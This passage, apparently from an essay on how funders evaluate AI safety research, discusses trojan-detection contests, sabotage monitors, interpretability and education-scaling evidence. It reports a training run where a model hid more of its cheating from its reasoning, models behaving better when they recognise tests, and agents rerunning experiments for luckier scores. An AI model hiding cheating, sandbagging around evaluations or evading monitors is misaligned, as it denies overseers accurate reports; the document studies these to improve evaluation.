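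The design of the test also affected which method looked better. Weight analysis suited models that the evaluators had made by altering an existing one, because a detector could examine what had changed. Trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. The evaluators reasonably preferred these models when they had the resources to train them, because they were more varied, but this choice favoured trigger inversion. Anyone designing a common test should check which methods each design choice favours.

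A more serious gap appeared when the evaluators tried the detectors on models left out of the official test. In one of the last rounds, a trojaned language model qualified for the test only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams had perfect scores on the 12 test models. On trojaned models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that often fails, so a perfect score on the hidden test was much less reassuring than it seemed. The evidence is limited because this check used only 12 trojaned models. In an earlier round on question answering, a similar change reduced the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

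Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfitted to particular rounds, and that one built for images often failed on language. They also found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like trojans, causing false alarms. Nobody can yet be certain of removing a trojan completely. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem that has made traditional detection methods obsolete. IARPA had planned the programme in 2019, when image classifiers were a natural place to start. It could not begin work on large language models until companies released suitable ones in 2023. A common task makes teams' results comparable, but a funder still has to keep checking that the task matters.

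It is also expensive to build. The evaluators produced another 28,235 models that were surplus or too inaccurate to use. Running the tests took far less equipment, at first a single machine with six graphics processors. Most of the cost therefore comes before the first team submits anything, and a funder with many similar projects can spread it over all of them.

### When the score improves and the problem doesn't

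A hidden test and an outside scorer stop teams from choosing a flattering measure, but the funder can still choose a bad one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used words connected with cheating, fell by 61% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), which a funder paying for less talk of cheating would have considered a great success.

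Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This was only one small run, but the comparison suggests that the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

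Scoring the same words on hidden data would have given the same misleading answer. The scorer needed a second measure, based on the solutions rather than on what the model wrote, to show whether it had cheated. A project that aims to change how a model talks about its behaviour should always test the behaviour separately.

A safety score can also rise simply because models are becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues scored many models on general capability and compared those scores with the models' results on popular safety tests. Results on several tests, including those for truthfulness and ethical knowledge, closely followed general capability. A developer could therefore improve these results by building a more capable model, without doing any safety work. Not every test had this problem, and on some, more capable models did worse.

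Some of the same researchers later built a test called MASK, which separates lying from ignorance by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it appears to believe without pressure. Larger models were more accurate on the test but no more honest. A safety funder can similarly separate the effect of a team's treatment from the model's existing abilities by comparing the treated model with an untreated copy. If the team switches to a newer model halfway through the project, the baseline has to change as well.

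Some techniques improve safety by making a model less useful. TrojAI's rounds on removing trojans dealt with this by multiplying two quantities:

fidelity = (share of successful attacks eliminated) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

One method, which pruned weights from the model, left attacks working 24% of the time, reduced clean models' accuracy to 51%, and had a fidelity of 0.52. Another, which corrected signals inside the model, left attacks working 7% of the time, kept accuracy at 98%, and had a fidelity of 0.97. Multiplying is a crude way to balance safety against usefulness, but it prevents a team from getting a high score by ruining the model.

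Even with good measures, work that is easy to score can crowd out work that matters more. The TrojAI teams put a lot of effort into tuning detectors for each round, which limited how well the early detectors worked elsewhere. A theorist who might prove that a whole class of monitors cannot work has no catch rate to report, and so would come last in a contest between monitors. Funders can protect such work by setting aside part of the exploratory budget for it before any scores arrive, since money will otherwise tend to go to projects simply because they have scores.

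### Interventions with no shared test

A funder can't test a policy project on held-out cases, but it can ask independent forecasters, before making a grant, how likely a legislature is to adopt a particular rule with the grant and without it. If they answer 13% and 10%, the funder can compare that three-point difference with the differences forecast for other policy projects aimed at similarly important rules. Because the forecast names a particular rule, recording it also prevents the team from later claiming that its goal was whatever happened to go well.

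However, the funder will see only one of the two futures, so it can never check the difference for a single grant. Checking it across many grants is also impractical, because telling a 13% success rate from a 10% one by conventional statistical standards would take nearly 1,800 funded efforts and as many unfunded ones. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether a committee will use the team's draft within six months, are easier to check, but a team can succeed at many such steps without changing any law.

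Training programmes offer better evidence because they reject some applicants. A funder can compare the lowest-ranked applicants admitted with the highest-ranked ones rejected, as Howell did with firms near the cutoff for Department of Energy grants. The two groups should be similar. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, which would be more informative beside the figure for applicants it narrowly rejected.

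Small courses have few applicants close to the admission line. Suppose 60% of those just above it later work in safety, compared with 40% of those just below. With ten people on each side, the standard error of the 20-point difference is 22 points, so the result is nearly useless. With 100 on each side, which would take several years or several courses, it falls to 7 points. The comparison also leaves out the strongest students, who may gain more or less than the borderline ones. Some rejected applicants will take another course, which makes the first course look less effective. And if an alumnus gets a job that an equally good rejected applicant would have filled, the course has changed who does the work without increasing the amount of it.

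When neither outcomes nor comparison groups are available, a funder can ask several people how many times as valuable one project is as another. This puts very different projects on one scale and exposes inconsistencies. Someone who values a course at three times a policy project, and the policy project at four times a monitor, should value the course at 12 times the monitor. If that person gives a much lower figure when asked directly, they should reconsider at least one of the three answers.

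These estimates are still opinions. In an exercise on nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018, the organiser gave participants a briefing that included subjective summaries, and later thought it might have influenced their answers. It would have been better to collect the estimates before showing participants anyone else's view. Even then, the judges could be wrong, and *TASTE* found that experienced researchers agreed barely more often than chance on most pairs of proposals. Relative estimates are most useful for finding large disagreements that a pilot could help settle.

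Of the three methods, only the comparison with near-miss applicants measures an effect, and it works only where a programme has more applicants than it can accept. None of the three can reliably rank a policy project against a monitoring technique. It seems better to divide the exploratory budget between kinds of work by judgement, and to use formal comparisons only for projects that could be evaluated with the same test.

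### What to write down before paying

When projects could take the same test, the funder can write down most of how it will compare them in one or two pages before it pays anyone. Suppose two teams want to build monitors for AI agents that write software. Team R's monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, and Team S's reads only the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. The funder can afford a $5 million scale-up grant for only one of them.

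| What to write down | Entry for the two monitors |
|---|---|
| Rival claims | Team R: reasoning reveals sabotage that actions do not. Team S: actions reveal enough, and reasoning can mislead. |
| What each claim predicts | Team R: its monitor will lead even when the agent never states its plan, because traces remain in the reasoning. Team S: its monitor will do about as well when the agent states its plan, and better when it does not. |
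| Simplest baseline | An ordinary AI model that sees the reasoning and the actions, with a one-paragraph instruction to flag sabotage |
| Hidden test | 4,000 honest runs and 800 sabotage runs. The agent states its plan in 400 of the sabotage runs and leaves it out in the other 400. |
| Measure | The share of sabotage caught when the monitor flags 1% of honest runs, calculated separately for each 400. The lower figure is the score. |
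| Outside scorer | A third group that builds the test, runs both monitors and the baseline, and has no stake in either project |

The Google result is the reason for taking the lower figure. A monitor that catches 95% of openly planned sabotage but 30% of the rest scores 30%, so Team R cannot win by doing well only on the cases that would disappear if agents stopped stating their plans. Fixing the false alarm rate at 1% prevents either team from catching more sabotage by flagging almost everything.

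The last entry is the result that would stop or scale each project:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Neither monitor beats the baseline by 10 points | Stop both |
| Only one beats the baseline by 10 points | Scale that one |
| Both do, and one leads the other by at least 10 points | Scale the leader |
| Both do, and they are less than 10 points apart | Scale the one that costs less to run |

The test has to be large enough that a ten-point gap between monitors is unlikely to arise by chance. If two equally good monitors each catch about 60% of sabotage, a gap of ten points or more would appear in about one in 250 tests with 400 runs, but in more than a third of tests with 40 runs. These figures account only for chance in which runs are in the test, not for differences between the teams or for agents that recognise a test and behave differently in it.

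The baseline may be the most valuable entry, because an ordinary model with a short instruction may be nearly as good as either team's monitor by the time the teams finish. General-purpose models improve quickly, as ARIA found when it cancelled its £18 million award. The scorer should therefore run the baseline with the best model available on the day of the test, not the best one available when the funder made the grants.

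Each team should get a small practice set and one scored attempt. TrojAI's experience suggests that repeated attempts would let teams tune their monitors to the hidden runs. If the funder wants a second round, it should pay for new runs.

Suppose each of the two teams receives $200,000 and the scorer receives $100,000. Scoring then uses a fifth of the exploratory money, which is a lot for two teams. Adding a third monitor would cost little more than running the same test again, so the funder should look for other serious candidates before building the test. Other donors with similar projects could also share the cost.

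A programme manager should still be free to depart from the rule, for example if the scorer made a mistake or a team's software failed for a reason that is easy to fix. The manager should then explain the decision in writing and have someone with no stake in the projects check the explanation. Others can tell that the manager has made an exception only if the rule was written beforehand.

Filling in the page may also show that Team R and Team S cannot name a result on which their claims differ. The pilots are then not worth funding together, and the funder learns this before spending the $500,000.

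## Whether a small result predicts what happens at scale

A fair test can show that one monitor beats another in a pilot, but the funder is choosing which monitor to pay for at full size, where it will face newer AI models and people who had no part in designing it. Staged funding and bandit methods both rest on the assumption that whatever does better in a pilot will usually do better at scale. If that assumption is wrong, reviews will stop the wrong projects, and shifting money towards early leaders will allocate it almost at random. A funder who rejects the assumption has good reason to rely on a programme manager's understanding of why something worked, or to start at full size.

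### What extra precision cannot fix

In the example of A and B, the strong pilot was right 80% of the time about whether B would work at full size. Suppose it is right 80% of the time only about whether B works in the pilot's own, easier conditions. Suppose also that B has a 90% chance of working in those conditions if it would work at full size, and a 40% chance if it would not. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 instead of 4, and the pilot's value falls from 9.5 to about 3. Even with no measurement error, the pilot's value would be only 6.75, compared with 17.5 for knowing how B would do at full size.

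When a pilot is run under easy conditions, a failure is more informative than a pass. If the pilot made no errors, a failure would cut B's chance of working at full size from 25% to about 5%, while a pass would raise it only to 43%.

The same limit applies when a funder compares two candidates by how much good they do. Let ρ be the correlation between the difference in their worth in a pilot and the difference at full size, and suppose both differences have the same standard deviation *s*. In the earlier formula for the value of a test, *r* becomes

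*r* = ρ × *s*² ÷ √(*s*² + σ²/*n*)

A larger grant raises *n*, which shrinks the random error, but *r* can never exceed ρ*s*. The table shows the value of a pilot large enough to eliminate random error, with *s* = 1 and σ = 4 as before.

| Correlation with full size | Value if the candidates start level | Value if one starts ahead by 1 | Test under full-size conditions that is worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
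| 1 | 0.40 | 0.083 | Unlimited |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.040 | 28 units |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 5 units |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 1.6 units |

At a correlation of 0.5, a pilot of 16 units provides no more information than 2.3 units of testing under full-size conditions. The full-size test is therefore better value unless it costs more than seven times as much per unit. Successive halving doesn't solve this problem. It would spend $700,000 on each finalist, but if that money only repeats the same small experiment, the funder gets a more precise estimate of the effect at small scale without testing the effect at full scale.

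There is no good estimate of this correlation for AI safety, but two lines of research suggest what can raise or lower it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for something a person could understand. Early results were promising enough to attract a large share of the effort in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Many features seemed to match recognisable concepts, and researchers could measure how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. But neither the matches nor the measured accuracy showed that the method would help make a model safer.

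In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tried their detectors on new kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Detectors that used sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less affected by accidental patterns. They then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

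Smith and colleagues changed direction partly because of this result and partly because other groups had been similarly disappointed when they tried to steer models or remove knowledge from them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the method on several tasks where it at first looked helpful, such as spotting poor-quality data, but got similar results from simple alternatives. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

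The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the harmful-intent task was a poor test of how well autoencoders break down a model's activity, because even a perfect breakdown might not produce better detectors than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is strong when the method fails on a single task, but weaker when it fails on several different ones. It is weaker still for a funder, who needs the method to be useful for something.

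Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later identified a more basic problem with the early measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they built an artificial test in which they knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A team funded to raise that 71% could have met every milestone without finding many more true features.

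The method still has defenders in 2026. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team now judges its work by measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a newer paper whose title says that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering models, in reply to earlier work that found the opposite. Many researchers still see the method as a useful source of hypotheses. A funder could reasonably support it for either purpose, but most of the original reasons for a large scale-up no longer hold.

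### Automated alignment research

AI agents can now run small safety experiments very cheaply, which makes the link between small and large results more important. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported setting nine agents to work on a problem that resembles humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

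PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Both models were small. The strong one had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the weak one had half a billion.

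Those scores came from judging which of two chat replies was better. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on judging mathematics and code. The best idea worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading ideas, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the larger model's preferences poorly, since they had tried only one simple method. They may be right, but a funder who had paid for scaling because of the 0.78 score would have had little evidence of a benefit at that point.

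Good methods can also fail on small models. Approaches that used reinforcement learning, or that taught the model through examples in its prompt, mostly failed in these experiments, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. A funder that screens methods on small models first could drop the ones that would do best on large models. This weakens the general rule that failure in easy conditions is strong evidence against an intervention, because small models aren't always easier to improve, even though they are cheaper to work with.

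The next study had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and had about half an hour of training time for each attempt. For every problem, the leading method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied a selected method for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

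Several features of the design probably helped the gains carry over to larger models. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. The increase in model size was also modest. Success at 4.7 times the size is useful evidence, but production models also differ in their training, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

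Small tests can also miss side effects. The agents' methods reduced the models' ability to follow precise instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed the check for lost ability on all ten, because it used 200 test prompts, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A company might accept such a loss in an experiment but not in a product.

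In one trial, Chen and colleagues also had an agent work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agent, which ran on a less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging evidence that agents can work at production level, but the trial doesn't show that methods transfer from small models, since it skipped them.

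Together, these studies suggest that cheap AI research will change what limits exploratory grants. At $22 an hour for an agent, a funder can afford to measure a small effect very precisely. It may be much harder to get access to a large model and find a developer willing to try the method in real training.

### When models recognise the test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In the work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated, and a funder should insist on the same rule.

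Suppose a model sabotages 10% of tasks when it believes they are real and 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2.8%. One treatment cuts real sabotage to 7%, which lowers the measured rate to 2.2%. Another has no effect on real sabotage but raises the share of tests the model recognises to 95%, which lowers the measured rate to about 1.5%. A funder relying on these results would scale the second treatment, and repeating the test would only make the funder more confident in that mistake.

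If more capable models recognise tests more often, and behave better when they do, a safety score could improve as an intervention is scaled up while real behaviour stays the same or gets worse. A funder can compare behaviour on tasks that look artificial with behaviour on tasks taken from ordinary use, and check whether each intervention changes how often the model recognises the test. If the treated model recognises more tests than the untreated one, their scores are not comparable.

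### Education programmes that worked the first time

Education funders have a longer record of repeating promising experiments. The US Department of Education's Investing in Innovation Fund (i3) awarded 172 grants totalling $1.4 billion between 2010 and 2016. Like Development Innovation Ventures, it required stronger evidence for larger grants. Development grants paid for tests of new ideas, while Validation and Scale-up grants paid to expand ideas that had already done well elsewhere.

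*Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 148 completed evaluations and found positive effects on students in 15% of Development grants, 48% of Validation grants and 56% of Scale-up grants. Earlier evidence was a useful guide, but about half the ideas that had worked before did not clearly work again.

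The comparison somewhat overstates the value of earlier evidence, because about a third of Development evaluations fell short of the department's standards and so could not count as successes. Excluding them raises the Development success rate to a little under a quarter. The odds of success were then between three and four times as high for projects with earlier evidence, which is close to the likelihood ratio of the strong pilot in the example of A and B. Some of the remaining difference arises because larger trials are better at detecting modest effects. About two-thirds of Scale-up grantees left many of the schools, teachers or students they served out of the evaluation, so even those results may not show how the programmes performed at full size.

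England's record is more discouraging. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools, first tests programmes under favourable conditions in "efficacy" trials, then tests some of the successful ones under ordinary conditions in larger "effectiveness" trials. *Scale-up of EEF efficacy trials to effectiveness trials* (Maxwell, Stiell and colleagues, 2021) compares the results for seven programmes. The effects are in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

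| Programme | Favourable conditions | Ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Improving Writing Quality | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Switch-on Reading | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Thinking, Doing, Talking Science | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Catch Up Numeracy | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Grammar for Writing | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Catch Up Literacy | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Mathematical Reasoning | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The programme with the smallest first result was the only one to keep its effect. The correlation between the first and second results is about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven programmes. Choosing only programmes with good first results also tends to hide any correlation that exists. Even so, the first results were almost no help in predicting the second. The average effect across all the trials that the EEF classed as efficacy trials was 0.04, and a funder who predicted 0.04 for every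 programme would have come much closer to the second results than one who expected the first results to repeat.

The figures for individual programmes can depend on which outcome researchers choose. Jonathan Haslam, writing in Schools Week, gave a fall from 0.76 to 0.11 for what appears to be the writing project, still a loss of more than four-fifths.

Some of the decline came from changes in the trials. Switch-on Reading moved from secondary pupils to young primary pupils. Two of the first trials assigned individual pupils at random, which tends to give larger effects than assigning whole classes or schools. Some programme developers also thought that "real world conditions" meant they should leave schools alone, and checked teaching quality less. A funder should decide in advance which of these changes scaling requires, because the others make a good programme look bad needlessly.

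### No Lean Season

The results of No Lean Season failed to repeat after much larger pilots. The charity Evidence Action ran the programme in northern Bangladesh, where landless families often go hungry before the harvest. It offered households small loans to pay for one member to travel elsewhere for work. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) report in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* that pilots in 2008 and 2014 covered 1,292 and 5,764 households. About 35% of households normally sent someone away to work, and the loan offer raised this by 25 to 40 percentage points.

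The programme then grew to more than 150,000 households a year. In 2018 the offer raised migration by only 12 percentage points in the original districts and had no effect in new ones, although people in both had similar incomes, education and migration histories. An earlier draft, *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (2022), reports a combined effect of 6 percentage points. The pilots had been large and well measured, and a funder could not have foreseen the drop from the data on the new districts.

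Mitchell and colleagues think the main cause was how loan officers chose whom to approach. The lender judged officers by the number of loans they made, and when the program ran at full size, officers couldn't reach everyone. People who already planned to travel were the easiest to lend to. Suppose that of every 100 households, 35 would send someone anyway, 30 would do so only with a loan, and 35 never would. An officer who can reach 50 households and picks them at random causes 15 extra trips. An officer who first approaches the 35 households that would send someone anyway, then 15 of the others at random, causes only about 7, but can report 42 borrowers who travelled, compared with about 33 for the first officer.

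The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. Only just over half of the households due to receive an offer in 2018 remembered one, and those most likely to travel anyway were the most likely to remember. Mitchell and colleagues ruled out the obvious alternative, that there were too many migrants for the available jobs, by comparing villages surrounded by different numbers of borrowers. An AI safety course could easily make the same mistake if a funder pays it according to how many graduates later work in the field, because its staff will do best by admitting people who were going to work there anyway.

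In 2019 Evidence Action closed the programme, which the charity GiveWell had earlier recommended to donors as one of its top charities. Evidence Action gave two reasons in *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*. The 2017 trial had been disappointing, and the charity had broken with its local partner over bribery allegations, which an independent investigation could not corroborate, and rebuilding might have taken one or two years. Evidence Action stressed that travel subsidies might still work. The case is therefore evidence that a good pilot can mislead, but it doesn't show that the underlying idea was wrong.

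### Why effects shrink

The economist John List and colleagues have studied why effects shrink at scale. The simplest reason is that a funder who picks the best of many pilots usually picks one whose result was inflated by luck. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, show that in the short run this bias grows with the number of researchers competing to find the largest effect. The same bias affected the agents' results in Chen and colleagues' study, since each reported method was the best of roughly 150. Of the 39 attempts at cheating that the researchers confirmed, 26 consisted of rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

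Pilots also tend to start where success is likely. Early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but they focused on adolescent women. A later study of a wider population found no effect. In AI safety, a team can choose a model on which its technique happens to work, or an AI company whose engineers are already keen to use it. These choices aren't necessarily dishonest, because a small team naturally starts with whoever is willing to help.

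An intervention can also work less well at scale because skilled staff are scarce. After an experiment in Tennessee found that smaller classes helped pupils, California reduced class sizes across the state. It had to hire many teachers with little experience or without full certification, which reduced the benefit. AI safety would face this problem if a course grew faster than the supply of good mentors, or if only the inventors of a monitoring technique could run it.

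Finally, an intervention can affect people outside it. In *Will It Scale?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2024), Al-Ubaydli and List describe a test in which higher fares led Uber drivers to work longer hours. When every driver got the higher fares, drivers spent some of the extra time taking passengers from one another. A safety technique could have a similar problem if attackers ignore it while few companies use it, then learn to evade it once it is common. Even a well-run pilot at one company would not reveal this.

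### Pilots that predict better

Al-Ubaydli and List recommend adding a third group to the usual comparison between an intervention and nothing. One group gets the intervention at its best, another gets it as it would be delivered at scale, and the third gets nothing. When List helped set up a preschool near Chicago, for instance, the team recruited the kind of teachers who would normally apply for such jobs, so that the trial covered ordinary teachers as well as excellent ones.

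To pilot a monitoring technique, the inventors could run one trial while engineers who have only the written instructions run another on ordinary company work. If both fail, the funder can drop the technique. If only the inventors succeed, the technique may be sound but not ready to scale, and a grant for better tools or training makes more sense than a large rollout. The funder could not tell these cases apart from a pilot with only one of the two groups.

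Testing under realistic conditions costs more, and Al-Ubaydli and List admit that expensive trials tend to favour famous institutions. A funder can limit the cost by testing many ideas cheaply first and adding realistic conditions only for the few that might receive a scale-up grant. The first round should then be lenient towards ideas that might need a larger model or a bigger team to work.

Testing at several sizes helps with those ideas. Suppose two training methods reduce a model's failures by these amounts, in percentage points, each with a standard error of 2:

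| Model size | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 12 | 5 |
| 8 billion | 10 | 7 |
| 32 billion | 8 | 9 |
| 128 billion, if the trends continue | 6 | 11 |

A funder who tested only the smallest model would be about 99% sure that X was better, and would be right about that model. But the trend suggests that Y has about an 88% chance of being better at 128 billion parameters, assuming that both methods keep to a straight line. That assumption could fail, because a model may suddenly gain an ability, such as recognising tests. The trend justifies paying for one test on a larger model before choosing, but spending $20 million on the trend alone would be risky.

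Funders should also expect the winning project to do worse than its pilot result. Suppose eight methods reduce failures by 4 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 5, and each pilot has a standard error of 5. The best pilot result will typically be about 14 points. If the funder repeats that pilot, it should expect about 9. If the correlation between true effects at pilot scale and at full scale is 0.5, and the average effect is no smaller at full scale, it should expect about 6.5 from scaling.

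The winner is still the most promising of the eight. But if an established method already achieves 8 points at full size, the funder should keep it, even though the pilot's result was nearly twice as good. A good use of the next $200,000 would be a second pilot, run by a different team on a larger model.

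## Whether funders stop weak projects, and what the threat does to researchers

A pilot can show that a project is weak, but it saves money only if the funder then stops paying. In the example where a pilot costing 1 came before a scale-up costing 10, the project had a 20% chance of a payoff of 40. Suppose the pilot always gives the right answer and the funder stops a failing project with probability *k*. Staging is then worth

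0.2 × (40 − 10) − 1 − 0.8 × (1 − *k*) × 10 = 5 − 8(1 − *k*)

This is positive only if *k* is above 0.375. A funder who stops three in four failing projects can expect to gain 3, while a funder who stops one in four can expect to lose 1.

Funders who rarely stop projects should therefore choose ones that would be worth funding in full. This project would be worth funding in full if it had a 50% chance of success.

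Funders can also stop projects too readily. Dropping a project that would have succeeded loses 30, whereas scaling a failure loses 10. But failures are four times as common here, so raising *k* from 50% to 90% adds 3.2. That is worthwhile unless the stricter funder also drops more than half of the successes.

### How often funders stop

ARPA-E has clear authority to end projects. In 2007 Congress expected the agency to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure" those that missed their milestones, according to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*.

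Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used internal records to study how the agency's managers used this power. The managers often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early research results than other projects that ended up the same size. Managers were probably cutting the weaker projects, although the cuts could also have disrupted teams and reduced their output.

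Most changes ARPA-E made to its projects gave them more time or money. On average, it added half a year to a project and $0.2 million to its budget, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, which relies on an earlier analysis by Goldstein and Kearney. The average initial award was $2.3 million. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that ARPA-E tended to give larger budgets to projects with good ratings and was far more likely to end those that missed major milestones.

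ARPA-E ended only 25 projects early. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) compares this with 440 completed projects, but the same chapter also counts only 234 completed by the end of 2015, so the rate was about 6% or 11%, depending on which count is used. By early 2014 the agency had ended 18 of the 362 projects it had funded, or 5%, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. Some programmes were stricter. One on power electronics cancelled two of its 14 projects within two years, which the assessment praised as active oversight.

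The rate was low even though the managers' own ratings suggest that more than a few projects were failing. Every quarter they rated each project green, yellow or red, where red meant that it had missed major milestones and might not recover. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. Of the 25 projects that ended early, 22 were red at the end, so ARPA-E stopped between one in eight and one in four of the projects that ever turned red.

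About a third of red projects had a better rating one quarter later. Some of them may not have actually improved, because managers could lower, postpone or drop targets that a team missed. Managers could also make later targets harder when a team was doing well. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, but the records don't show how often managers were adapting sensibly to new results and how often they were sparing a weak project.

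Ending a grant early is also different from declining to scale it. ARPA-E held separate competitions in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024 for money to scale technologies it had already funded (Department of Energy, 2025). A project that loses or never enters gets no more money from the competition. The early termination rate therefore understates how often ARPA-E declines to scale a weak project. A funder who finds it hard to stop projects can copy this arrangement by letting every exploratory grant expire and requiring a new application for the scale-up grant.

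The US Advanced Technology Program, or ATP, which shared the cost of risky industrial research, made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004. Of these, 77 ended early, for the following reasons:

| Reason for ending early | Share of the 77 projects |
|---|---|
| Change in the company's goals, market or ownership | 56% |
| Lack of technical progress | 14% |
| Project no longer met the programme's criteria | 12% |
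| Financial distress | 10% |
| Early success | 5% |
| Disagreement between partners | 3% |

Lack of technical progress ended only about 11 projects, or 1.4% of all awards. Including every project that no longer met the criteria, some because of poor performance, raises this to about 2.6%. Some of the 768 projects were still running in 2004, so the final rates may have been higher. But a programme meant for risky research probably had more projects than this in serious technical trouble. Most of the early endings came from changes in the companies' business, which would have happened without any review of the research.

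Venture capitalists have stronger reasons to stop, since they lose their own and their investors' money if they continue too long. In *Throwing good money after bad*, Guler (2007) studied American venture capital investments from 1989 to 2004. Firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds of funding, even though the expected returns were falling. Interviews and other evidence suggested that this was due to politics inside the firms and pressure from co-investors.

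Continuing a project that has become less promising can be the right choice. Suppose a project would cost 10 and had an expected benefit of 12. After the funder has spent 6, the expected benefit falls to 7. The total cost now exceeds the expected benefit, but finishing the project costs only 4 more, so the funder should continue. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls this "rational escalation". Guler's result is still worrying because expected returns fell as firms became more reluctant to stop, but falling returns alone do not show that a particular investment should have ended.

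### When no result counts as failure

Someone has to decide that a project has failed before it can be stopped, and a research team can nearly always propose something else to try. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that this undermines much of the case for treating research as an option. The holder of a financial option can see its market value, cannot change that value, and has to decide by a fixed date whether to use the option. Research projects usually have no market value or deadline to guide the decision, and the team's own work affects what they are worth.

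A missed milestone shows only that a team did not succeed with the time and money it had. It might succeed with more money, a different method or a different use for the technology. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". People working on a project also have more to lose from its closure than the executives who oversee many projects. At one firm, managers used the term "death row" for projects that the firm had formally recognised should end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

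AI safety teams can change their projects' goals just as easily. A monitor that misses sabotage may still help engineers find ordinary bugs. Sparse autoencoders were disappointing as detectors, but their supporters still value them as a source of hypotheses. These new goals may be sound. But if seven in ten failing teams can persuade the funder to scale their project for a new purpose that turns out no better, *k* is only 0.3 and staging loses 0.6 on average.

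Adner and Levinthal propose setting goals, methods and deadlines tightly at the start. They admit that this can waste unexpected discoveries, so they think the options approach suits a foreign factory or a technology licence better than an open-ended research project.

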